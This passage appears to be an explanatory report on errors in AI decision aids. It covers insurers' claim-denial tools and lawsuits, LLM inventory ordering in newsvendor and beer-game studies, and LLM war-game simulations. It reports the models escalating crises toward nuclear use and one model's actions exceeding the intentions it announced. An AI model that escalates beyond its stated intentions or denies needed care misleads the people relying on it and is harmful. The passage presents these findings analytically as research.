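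The lawsuit also cites an investigation by STAT, a health news publication. According to Healthcare Finance News, STAT found that UnitedHealth had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length that nH Predict forecast. Employees who missed the goal risked discipline, the newsletter reports. These remain allegations in the case.

On a forecast of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. A goal applied to each patient would leave almost no room for individual needs, while one applied to an average over many patients could let long stays offset short ones. Either goal would make the tool harder to evaluate, because staff would be trying to match its forecasts.

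UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. A naviHealth spokesperson called it "a guide" to the care a patient may need, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. In its 2026 memorandum, UnitedHealth says that medical directors have never relied on the tool to refuse a stay in advance, and that coordinators stopped using it for those decisions in May 2023. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken had the fractures, that appeals followed and that the plan did not cover his care after the denial, but it rejects most of the other allegations.

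The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites an October 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time as the tool, so the increase doesn't show which was responsible.

The case against UnitedHealthcare may never establish how often the denials were wrong. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two contract claims to proceed, which depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Either side could therefore win without the court deciding whether any denial was medically wrong.

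On 9 March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents in all seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, though only in part for most of them. The order covers how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, how UnitedHealth's AI Review Board oversaw it, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators. It exempts the tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines. The documents may show what the company intended and knew, but the plaintiffs' experts will find it hard to test the tool's forecasts without the code and data. The court postponed deciding whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company then got an extension to 29 April (Hilton, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*).

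Class certification would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, but the court had not granted it by early September 2026. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December to request certification and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. On 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told the parties to propose other new dates, so the case may be delayed further.

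At the same hearing, the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices that a regulator has accepted. The defence responds to the argument in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members paid too much for their plans because they did not get the promised review of their claims. An expert could estimate that overpayment without determining which denials were wrong.

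### Why a 90% overturn rate is not a 90% error rate

The 90% in the complaint is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. According to Healthcare Finance News, it refers to appeals heard by federal administrative law judges. The complaint also states that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Barrows and Hagood (2023), in *Class Action Complaint*, give the same 0.2% in their suit against Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict. This suggests the figure is a general estimate rather than a count from either insurer's records.

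Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 of them, and judges reverse 180 and uphold 20. Even if every ruling is correct, any number of the other 99,800 denials could be wrong, so the total number of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 180 (0.18%) to 99,980 (99.98%).

In general, if *a* is the share of denials appealed, *v* the overturn rate and *w* the wrongful share of all denials, then

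$$a v \;\le\; w \;\le\; 1 - a(1-v)$$

The two bounds differ by 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both bounds without narrowing the gap. HEALTH CARE un-covered also reports that plans reversed 97% of appealed denials processed by naviHealth, but for the same reason, that figure doesn't determine the overall error rate either.

Broader figures for Medicare Advantage give somewhat narrower bounds. According to the newsletter, insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment) in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. If those figures were exactly 12% and 80%, between 9.6% and 97.6% of the denials were wrongful, or about 307,000 to 3.1 million. The true rate remains very uncertain, but even the lower bound is a large number of denials.

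Where the rate falls within the bounds depends on who appeals. Each row of this table is consistent with 0.2% of denials being appealed and 90% of those being reversed:

| Wrongful share of all denials | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Correctly denied patients who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.36% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 0.18% | 2% |

The share of denials that are wrongful is 90% only if wrongly and rightly denied patients are equally likely to appeal. If wrongly denied patients are nine times as likely to appeal, the share is 50%. Patients with strong cases probably do appeal more often, since their doctors may encourage them, and this would put the true share below 90%. But some patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal, so the size of the difference is unknown.

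A reasonable denial can still be overturned, for example if the patient's doctor supplies a missing record or the judge interprets the coverage rules more generously. The overturn rate also does not measure the accuracy of nH Predict's forecasts. If the tool made 10,000 forecasts, 1,000 were followed by denials, and 900 of those denials were wrong, then 90% of the denials would be wrong, but only 9% of the forecasts would have been followed by a wrongful denial.

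HEALTH CARE un-covered also argues that the errors are overwhelmingly denials of necessary care. Appeals can't establish this, because patients don't appeal when an insurer pays for care they didn't need. To find the rates of both kinds of error, independent doctors would have to review random samples of unappealed denials and of approvals.

### Cigna's fixed rule

The insurer Cigna uses a program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", that can refuse claims without making forecasts. It checks whether the treatment on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. This is a fixed rule, written by people rather than learned from past cases.

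A ProPublica review cited by CBS News found that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated process. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a lawsuit alleges that this process, PxDx, let the doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If both figures are right, the 300,000 denials took doctors about 83 hours in total. Cigna is contesting the suit. On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to certify a class of 3 million members, Hoff (2026) reports for Law360.

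A fixed rule makes the same error on every claim with the same codes. If its list of approved uses for a blood test omits a legitimate one, the insurer will deny every patient who needs the test for that reason, but anyone who can read the list can find the omission. Errors in a predictive model such as nH Predict are harder to find, because they may affect only patients with a particular combination of age, illness and living situation. To find them, someone has to compare the forecasts with what patients actually needed.

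An LLM could read the doctor's whole letter and notice a reason for treatment that the codes leave out. But its answers might be inconsistent, and since LLMs tend to enforce stated limits strictly, it might refuse a patient who narrowly missed a requirement. The disputes over nH Predict and PxDx don't show how an LLM would judge these cases because, as the sources describe them, neither tool is an LLM.

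### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval before treatment. It reviewed fewer than 400,000 requests for approval in 2023, while Medicare Advantage insurers reviewed nearly 50 million, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. In January 2026, the government began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

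Under the WISeR pilot, technology companies use AI and human reviewers to assess requests for treatments that the government considers especially prone to fraud or waste. Examples include skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators, according to a legal analysis (Mondaq, 2026). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, using standardised, evidence-based procedures. It hopes to reduce care that lacks clinical support, improve patients' outcomes and control spending.

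The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the safeguards and performance of the WISeR pilot. It did not ask the court to stop the pilot. The EFF alleges that approval rates in Texas fell far below the roughly 92% typical of Medicare Advantage. A white paper by the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, as summarised by HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that one contractor in Washington had approved 47% of the requests it had decided by 30 March. The white paper calls for an end to the pilot.

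These rates are not directly comparable with the 92%. Medicare Advantage insurers review many kinds of care, while WISeR covers treatments chosen because the government suspects that many requests are unjustified. If 53% of the requests in Washington were unjustified, a perfect reviewer would also approve 47%. Independent doctors would need to examine the requests the contractor refused to determine whether it was too strict.

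The contractors' pay is a more specific reason for concern. The EFF alleges that they can collect up to 20% of the savings from denied care. At that rate, a contractor would earn 2,000 dollars by refusing a 10,000-dollar treatment and nothing by approving it. A wrongful refusal that nobody appeals would pay as much as a correct one, so the payment would encourage contractors to adopt a lower cost ratio than a doctor might. The clinicians' judgement is supposed to prevent that, so the pilot depends heavily on how independently they work.

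### Learning from past denials

KFF Health News describes Stanford University research on the risks of training AI on records from a system with many wrongful denials. Michelle Mello, a co-author, warned that AI could make such a system worse or "at least replicate a bad human system". A record of past decisions shows what the insurer decided and not what the patient needed, so when a model is trained to predict those decisions, a wrongful denial counts as a correct answer.

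Training a model on human decisions can reduce some errors and increase others. Suppose human reviewers wrongly refused 30% of the claims for a certain condition, with no pattern visible in the records. A model that always returns the most common decision would approve all of these claims, improving on the reviewers. But if the reviewers had wrongly refused 60%, the same model would refuse every claim, which would remove the noise in their decisions but make their bias worse.

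Correcting the records after successful appeals would help only a little. In the Medicare Advantage example, appeals overturned about 9.6% of all denials. The developer could relabel those, but any wrongful denial among the rest would still train the model to deny claims.

Forecasts of how long patients need care can perpetuate their own errors in a similar way. Suppose some patients need 30 days of care, but a model forecasts 20 and their insurer stops paying after 20 days. If the insurer records only the days it paid for, these stays will all appear to have lasted 20 days, and a new model trained on those records will again forecast 20. If the records also include the days families paid for themselves, the next forecast will be longer, but it will still be too short if some patients went home because they couldn't afford to stay.

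Mello also said the research team had found "real positives alongside the risks". CBS News cites the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate that AI could automate 50% to 75% of the manual work of approving requests, such as gathering medical information and checking it against patients' records. The American Medical Association praised AI for speeding up approvals but wanted a person to examine the patient's records before any denial.

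An insurer could get much of this benefit by letting a program approve requests but not refuse them, as naviHealth does with its care coordinators. Patients with straightforward cases would get an answer quickly, and doctors would decide the rest. A systematic error would then cause delays instead of automatic refusals, although the delays could still repeatedly affect the same kind of patient.

### Prices that drive customers away

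Insurers also underwrite, which means they decide whom to cover and at what price. An underwriting error can change who the customers are. Suppose an insurer has two classes of 10,000 customers each, and every customer costs it 1,000 dollars a year. Its model prices one class at 900 dollars and the other at 1,100. If no customers switch insurers, the two errors cancel out.

But the low price attracts 2,000 more people to the first class, and the high price drives away half of the second. The insurer now loses 1.2 million dollars on the first class and makes only 500,000 on the second. It will notice the loss when claims exceed premiums. It is less likely to notice that it overcharged the second class, because once those customers leave, it stops collecting evidence that they would have been cheaper to cover than its model predicted. They can find a better price elsewhere only if other insurers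 don't make the same error.

### Rules on human review

Federal and state rules mostly address automated denials by requiring a human decision. Mondaq describes a 2024 federal rule as holding that AI should not be the sole basis for denying coverage under Medicare or Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The state laws it summarises differ in how much they ask of the reviewer:

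| State | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Clinical staff must individually review every denial of prior authorisation, and medical directors must use independent judgement |
| Maryland and Nebraska | Insurers may not deny, delay or modify care solely because of an AI or algorithm's determination |
| California and Illinois | Clinicians must lead an individual assessment |
| Indiana | A person must review the patient's medical record before an automated system reduces a claim on grounds of medical necessity |

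Nevada also prohibits insurers from relying solely on AI for adverse decisions. When Mondaq published its summary, Connecticut, Illinois and Maryland were considering further bills. The Trump administration is trying to override state regulation of AI, according to KFF Health News.

The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a doctor who approves a batch of automated refusals at one a second, without opening a patient's file, has arguably still made a human decision. Arizona's law goes further by requiring an individual review and barring medical directors from relying solely on recommendations from any other source. It may still be hard to enforce, because reviewers tend to defer to a machine's output even when they are free to reject it.

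Most of these rules also apply only once an insurer is about to refuse, delay or reduce care, so they don't control how a program selects cases for review. If a forecast sends one group of patients to review twice as often as another, the first group will have more chances to receive a wrongful denial, even if a physician examines every file individually, as Arizona requires.

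## Ordering errors that grow along a supply chain

A shop that orders stock faces a trade-off similar to the one in triage. If it orders too little, it loses sales, and if it orders too much, it has to store the surplus or throw it away. The simplest version is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller buys newspapers before knowing how many people will want one and can't sell the leftovers the next day.

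Let $c_u$ be the profit lost on each unit the seller is short, and $c_o$ the loss on each unit left over. One more newspaper brings in $c_u$ if someone buys it and costs $c_o$ if nobody does. The seller should keep adding newspapers until the expected gain from the next one no longer exceeds the expected loss, which happens at the quantity *q* where

$$P(\text{demand} \le q) = \frac{c_u}{c_u + c_o}$$

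If running one unit short costs a seller three times as much as having one unit left over, the seller should order enough to meet all demand on 75% of days.

### An exaggerated human error

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave this problem to three LLMs. Each unit sold for 12 francs, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. In the high-margin version, a unit cost 3 francs, so the best order was 225. In the low-margin version, it cost 9 francs, so the best order was 75. The models placed orders over 15 rounds and learned the actual demand after each one. The human figures come from an experiment published in 2000.

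| Average order | Low margin | High margin |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 75 | 225 |
| People | 134 | 177 |
| GPT-4 | 175 | 182 |
| GPT-4o | 169 | 176 |
| LLaMA-8B | 158 | 148 |

People tend to order too close to average demand, which was about 150 units here, so they buy too much when margins are low and too little when margins are high. GPT-4 exaggerated the low-margin error, exceeding the best order by 100 units, compared with 59 for people. At low margins, a seller who always placed the best order, 75 units, would make about 114 francs a round on average. Always ordering 134 units, the human level, would make about 46, and always ordering 175, GPT-4's level, would lose about 84. At high margins the error costs little, since ordering 177 or 182 units would earn at least 95% of the maximum profit.

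GPT-4's better result at high margins may be partly luck, because its orders barely changed with the margin. Liu and colleagues also tested two other patterns of demand. Across all six conditions, GPT-4's average order stayed between 164 and 182, while the best order ranged from 75 to 225.

Including the formula in the prompt helped some models. When demand lay between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o's average order with the formula was within about one unit of the optimal quantity. GPT-4 still ordered 13 units too few at high margins. It sometimes calculated the right quantity and then changed it, citing the risk of a surplus.

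Liu and colleagues conclude that a more sophisticated model can order worse than a simpler one, which they call a "paradox of intelligence". The evidence for this as a general rule is weak, because GPT-4o did nearly as badly as GPT-4 without the formula. GPT-4o is also the newer model, so its better results could equally reflect progress.

### Do newer models order better?

All three models are now old. Zhi Chen, one of the researchers, says in CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?* that the biases persist in newer LLMs, though not always for the same reasons. The article gives no figures for the newer models.

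In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, 600 of them based on sales records from the clothing retailer H&M. Unsold stock carried over to the next period, demand could change without warning, and some deliveries never arrived. They compared the models with a standard formula that estimates demand from past sales and sets each order to bring stock up to a target level.

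A seller who loses more from a missed sale should keep more stock. Baek and colleagues therefore measured how often each method had stock left over at three cost ratios (the profit on a sale divided by the cost of holding a unit for one period):

| Cost ratio | Formula | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 74% |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 19 | 60% | 76% |

Delivery delays make it impossible to reach the ideal percentages, so the change down each column is more informative than the levels. The formula's figure rose by 13 percentage points and Gemini's by only 3. Gemini therefore had much the same weakness as GPT-4, holding a similar amount of stock whatever the cost of running out.

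Even so, Gemini earned 49% of the profit that a perfect match between stock and demand would bring, while the formula earned 45%. Most of the advantage came from problems in which deliveries were unreliable. Gemini earned 35% on these and the formula 15%, because Gemini could infer that an order had gone missing. When deliveries were reliable, the formula did better than Gemini on invented demand and about as well on the H&M records.

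Gemini did best, at 54%, when it saw the formula's recommendation and could override it. *SabreAgent* (2026), a paper on using LLMs to design ordering systems, reports that the recommendation raised Grok's score from 46% to 51% but left GPT-5 Mini's at 46%.

### Why swings grow

An ordering error can grow at every stage of a supply chain because each company treats the orders it receives as evidence of demand, whereas an insurer's errors on separate claims only add up. The growth of swings in orders from the retailer back to the manufacturer is called the bullwhip effect.

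The effect can occur even if every company follows a sensible rule. Suppose that deliveries take *L* weeks and that a retailer forecasts weekly demand by averaging its last *p* weeks of sales. It wants enough stock, on its shelves or on the way, to last *L* weeks. Every week it replaces what it has just sold and then adjusts for any change in the forecast. The forecast changes because the latest week's sales, $D_t$, enter the average while the sales from *p* weeks earlier leave it. The order is therefore

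$$q_t = D_t + \frac{L}{p}\,(D_t - D_{t-p})$$

If sales in different weeks are unrelated, the variance of these orders, divided by the variance of sales, is

$$\left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 = 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}$$

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) derived this expression as a lower bound in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*. The true ratio can be higher because retailers also hold safety stock against unexpected demand. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (2017) points out that retailers' orders vary more if they keep re-estimating how much of this stock they need.

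With *L* at 2 and *p* at 4, the ratio is 2.5. Suppose the shop sells 100 units every week except one, when it sells 108. It will then order 112, and four weeks later, when the 108 drops out of the average, it will order 96. The supplier sees orders vary by 16 units, twice the 8-unit variation in customers' purchases.

If each company sees only the orders it receives, the variance after three such stages is at least 2.5³, or about 15.6, times that of sales. If all three can see the shop's sales, they no longer mistake one another's adjustments for changes in demand. The delivery times still add up to six weeks, however, and putting *L* = 6 into the expression gives a minimum of 8.5 times the variance of sales.

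*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue in which people reduced the bullwhip effect by sharing inventory data but did not eliminate it.

The formula also shows that overreacting to recent sales increases the variance. A company that forecast from the last week alone (*p* = 1) would multiply the variance by 13 at a single stage. Averaging over twelve weeks would multiply it by only 1.4, but the company would take longer to notice a real change in demand.

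### Do LLMs chase recent demand?

The evidence on whether LLMs overreact in this way is mixed. In the newsvendor experiments with uniform demand, GPT-4o moved its order towards the latest demand in 83% to 100% of the rounds that followed its largest errors, compared with 17% to 38% for people. But *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested five LLMs and reports less demand-chasing than in people.

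Zhao and colleagues measured the correlation between each order and the previous demand, whereas Liu and colleagues counted how often orders moved toward the previous demand, however small the change. People often left their order unchanged, which kept their count low. Random variation can also raise a model's count, even if the model ignores demand completely, because after an unusually high order, demand and the next order are both usually lower than that order. The correlation is therefore probably the better measure of overreaction.

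### LLMs in the beer game

The beer game is a classroom exercise in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each player decides how much to order every week, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Goods take time to arrive, and players pay for both surplus stock and unfilled orders.

Zhao and colleagues found a bullwhip effect in all five models when LLMs played every role. Their ratios compare the standard deviation of demand at neighbouring stages, so they are not directly comparable with the variance ratios above (a variance ratio of 2.5 is a standard deviation ratio of about 1.6). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the largest bullwhip ratio, 28.6, although it had shown no pull towards average demand in the newsvendor problem. A model that does well in a test on single orders may therefore do badly in a supply chain.

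Giving the models information about their partners generally helped. The two ratios reported for Qwen 2.5 fell from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7. GPT-4o's ratios fell almost to zero, but Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model copying its partners rather than ordering better.

For a comparison with people, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, used results from more than 100 students who had played the same game. Older LLMs cost the chain roughly twice as much as the student teams did. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students' and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small reasoning model, were 77% lower. In this game, then, newer models did order better on average, but their costs varied greatly over 30 runs with identical customer demand:

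| | Average cost | Costliest run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 |

Judging by the percentages, student teams' costs averaged roughly 6,000 to 7,000. GPT-5 mini's worst run therefore cost more than a typical student team's, although some student teams presumably did badly too.

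Long and colleagues then held customer demand at four units every week. The models' orders still varied from run to run, increasingly so towards the factory, so the models themselves were causing the variation. Using the most common of 100 answers for each order did not stabilise the chain. The researchers attribute this to systematic ordering errors, such as overreacting to a backlog or failing to account for goods already on the way, because repeated sampling reproduces them. A small difference in an early week also changes the stock levels on which all later orders are based.

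A budget that capped each order reduced costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. Telling every model what customers were buying that week reduced costs by 18% and 25%, respectively. But adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it made the more advanced models do worse than they did with current demand alone.

Further training Qwen-3 4B was more effective, but it drew on the experience of all four roles. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the extreme orders remained. This could be a serious obstacle in practice because the stages of a real supply chain often belong to different companies, which may not want to share their costs. If several retailers use the same model, the swings in their orders may also coincide at a shared supplier instead of cancelling out.

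### What companies delegate

Companies have long used ordering formulas. In the usual arrangement, as Baek and colleagues describe it, a formula recommends an order and a person accepts, changes or rejects it. According to Long and colleagues, most uses of LLMs in supply chains have so far been narrow, with a single model handling one task such as forecasting demand. Liu and colleagues mention that Zara uses AI to optimise its stock and Siemens uses it to automate logistics, from forecasting to tracking inventory. These descriptions don't show whether an LLM is involved or whether a program can place an order without approval.

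The orders and losses in all these experiments were simulated. The results show how an LLM might behave if a company let it order stock, but not that any company has lost money this way.

Baek and colleagues also tested how much authority to give the LLM, in a classroom experiment with 69 participants. Each arrangement's score is again a share of the profit from a perfect match between stock and demand:

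| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 38% |
| Person, advised by the formula | 47% |
| LLM, advised by the formula | 48% |
| LLM, with guidance from a person every four periods | 46% |
| Person, advised by the formula and the LLM | 53% |

People improved the results when they decided every order themselves, but not when they only gave occasional guidance. Deciding every order helped partly because people noticed missing deliveries that the LLM had overlooked. But the participants managed only three products, one at a time, and could read the LLM's reasons before each order. A planner responsible for thousands of products would have to approve most orders with much less thought.

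## Crisis advice and escalation in foreign policy

Two states in a crisis can each amplify the other's exaggerations, whereas exaggerated orders in a supply chain pass only from the shop back to the factory. Each government treats the other's latest move as evidence of its intentions, then replies with a move that the other interprets in the same way. A government that follows slightly too forceful advice may soon face a more forceful version of its own move.

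### How small overreactions compound

Suppose two rival governments each rely on an adviser that always recommends a reply 10% stronger than the move it answers. If the first move has strength $x_0$, the strength after *n* replies is

$$x_n = x_0 \times 1.1^n$$

After ten replies, the level is about 2.6 times that of the first move. No single reply would look reckless to someone who compared it only with the move before. Other combinations of advisers give very different results:

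| Strength of replies, relative to the move they answer | After 10 replies | After 20 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides 10% stronger | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| Both sides equal | 1 | 1 |
| One side 10% stronger, the other 10% weaker | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Both sides 10% weaker | 0.35 | 0.12 |

If one side's adviser recommends answering each move with *a* times its strength, and the other side's recommends *b* times, each pair of replies multiplies the strength by *a* × *b*. The crisis grows if this product is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, so a restrained adviser on one side can offset an aggressive one on the other. But if both governments use the same model, their advisers probably share any tendency to overreact, so neither offsets the other.

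A program can escalate a crisis without recommending anything. If it describes every rival move as 10% more hostile than it is, and officials respond in proportion to the description, hostility grows as fast as if the program had recommended responses that were 10% too strong. A program that only summarises intelligence reports could therefore contribute as much to a crisis as one that proposes military action.

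Real crises are less regular than this calculation assumes. Hostility has no natural unit, and governments can wait, talk privately or refuse to cross a particular line. The calculation shows how a slight difference could matter, but it is not evidence that one has. It also gives researchers a reason to study games with many moves, because a single answer that is 10% too strong would be hard to detect.

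### The war games of 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran such a game for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, and Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe its design in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each run, one LLM played eight invented nations over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. Runs began in a neutral situation, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0.

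All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and without a predictable pattern. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation and that nuclear attacks were rare. The scoring weighted those attacks heavily, though, adding 60 points to a nation's escalation score for a nuclear action and subtracting 2 for a peace negotiation. No people played the game, so the results don't show whether the models escalated more than people would have.

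*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) did include a human baseline, comparing LLMs with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario, according to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The models in both studies are long out of date, so the studies are now useful mainly as examples of method.

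### Nuclear crises between models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reported a longer and more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, in which each side led a fictional nuclear power. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

In every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options. Payne scored these from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of them. A move at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

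Games set in the same crisis could end very differently depending on which models played. In one scenario, allies were watching to see whether each leader would back down:

| Players | Length | Most severe action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 16 turns | Threat to destroy major cities |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 19 turns | Nuclear strike on a homeland military base |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 40 turns | Announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration |

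One would expect this pattern if Claude and Gemini tended to raise the level and GPT-5.2 did not. But each pair played only one game, and most games had accidents, so chance could also explain some of the difference.

Payne's data include both kinds of exaggeration, in reading a move and in answering it. Gemini overestimated the severity of its opponents' actions by an average of 55 points, while GPT-5.2 underestimated it by 43. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones went further, so an opponent that prepared for the announced move would face a harsher one.

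Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves for which Payne could observe a response. Payne concludes that nuclear threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, but the 25% figure alone doesn't establish this, because the other 75% includes opponents who stayed at the same level.

### Nuclear use or nuclear signalling?

Payne's paper reports nuclear signalling, meaning threats and preparations, in 95% of the games. It gives the same figure for tactical nuclear use, meaning attacks with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets. Accounts of the results differ over which of these the 95% describes. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies it to signalling in the headline but quotes Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use.

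The two figures are compatible. Each of the 21 games had two sides, making 42 appearances. In 41 of them, the model at least signalled that it might use nuclear weapons, so both sides did so in 20 games, or 95%. In 32 appearances, the model reached the level that Payne counts as tactical use. Two of the ten appearances that fell short of it came from GPT-5.2's game against itself. If the other eight came from eight different games, at least one side reached that level in 20 games, also 95%.

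However, the label "tactical use" is too broad, because it covers every option from 450 points upwards, including two that only threaten a nuclear strike. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat without the game having reached actual nuclear use. If these occurred in three separate games without a strike, nuclear weapons would have been used in 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. Some of the strikes may also have been accidents, because the simulation could turn a threat into an attack. The 95% figure is therefore sound for signalling by both sides, but only an upper limit for nuclear use.

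The 95% figure is also a share of games, and the share of decisions is much smaller. Payne counts 28 choices at or above 450 points that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also chosen this level in the last turn of every game, the total would be only 70 of 658 choices, or 11%. An average game contained about 31 choices. If each had an independent 9% chance of reaching this level, 95% of games would contain at least one such choice.

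### Why no model withdrew

None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most conciliatory action they took, 45 times in all, was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. This is a retreat for a side that has already advanced, so "no withdrawals" means that no model gave up anything it had held at the start.

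The rules partly explain this. In each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that conceded lost ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The scenarios also discouraged compromise. In one, the models were told that weakness would cause allies to defect, and in another that survival required "decisive nuclear action". Escalation wasn't inevitable, as GPT-5.2's 40-turn game against itself shows, but a model that treated the task as a game to win had good reason to escalate.

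The study had no human players, so it cannot show whether the models were more aggressive than people. Payne contrasts the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons with the absence of their use in war since 1945, but leaders in that period risked real deaths, while a human player in this game would have risked only losing. Officials or students playing by the same rules might also have refused to make concessions, in which case there would be no systematic difference to explain. A comparison with human players could also show that the models are even further from human judgement than the historical record suggests.

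### A comparison with students

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with people in March 2026. The human decisions came from four training exercises for graduate students at American universities. Three concerned tensions in the Middle East, the Arctic and the Taiwan Strait, and the fourth a wildfire in the United States. Groups of students each represented a government, company or other organisation. They made one economic, one security and one political decision per round, with three to six options for each. The models received the same background material and options, and their choices matched the students' in these shares of decisions:

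| | Round 1 (63 decisions) | Round 2 (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

With three to six options, random choices would match the students' between 17% and 33% of the time. The better models clearly exceeded that range in the first round, but none exceeded it in the second.

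Solopova and colleagues asked each model to choose every country's moves for both rounds in a single reply. The students discussed the results of the first round before making their second set of choices, but the models had no results to respond to. This points to a simpler explanation of the second-round figures than the one Solopova and colleagues suggest, which is that the models updated their strategies differently from people as events unfolded. The figures don't show how a model would react to the same events. The models also couldn't misjudge a rival, because each one chose the moves for all sides.

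All six models chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, and so did the students. This escalation is therefore not unique to machines, although some models escalated more than the students did. Models and students agreed most in the wildfire exercise, which called for cooperation, and least in the Arctic exercise.

The models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability and avoiding escalation, which GPT-4o classified as the primary argument in 34% to 38% of their explanations. An official who judged the advice by its tone might think the recommended actions were more cautious than they were. The students were not government officials, however, and their choices don't show which policy would have worked.

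### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The benchmark that Jensen and colleagues published in August 2026 is much larger but covers single decisions rather than whole crises. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about how far to escalate a conflict, and the rest concern arms control, whether to acquire nuclear weapons and how to stop other states from acquiring them. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to some scenarios. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses.

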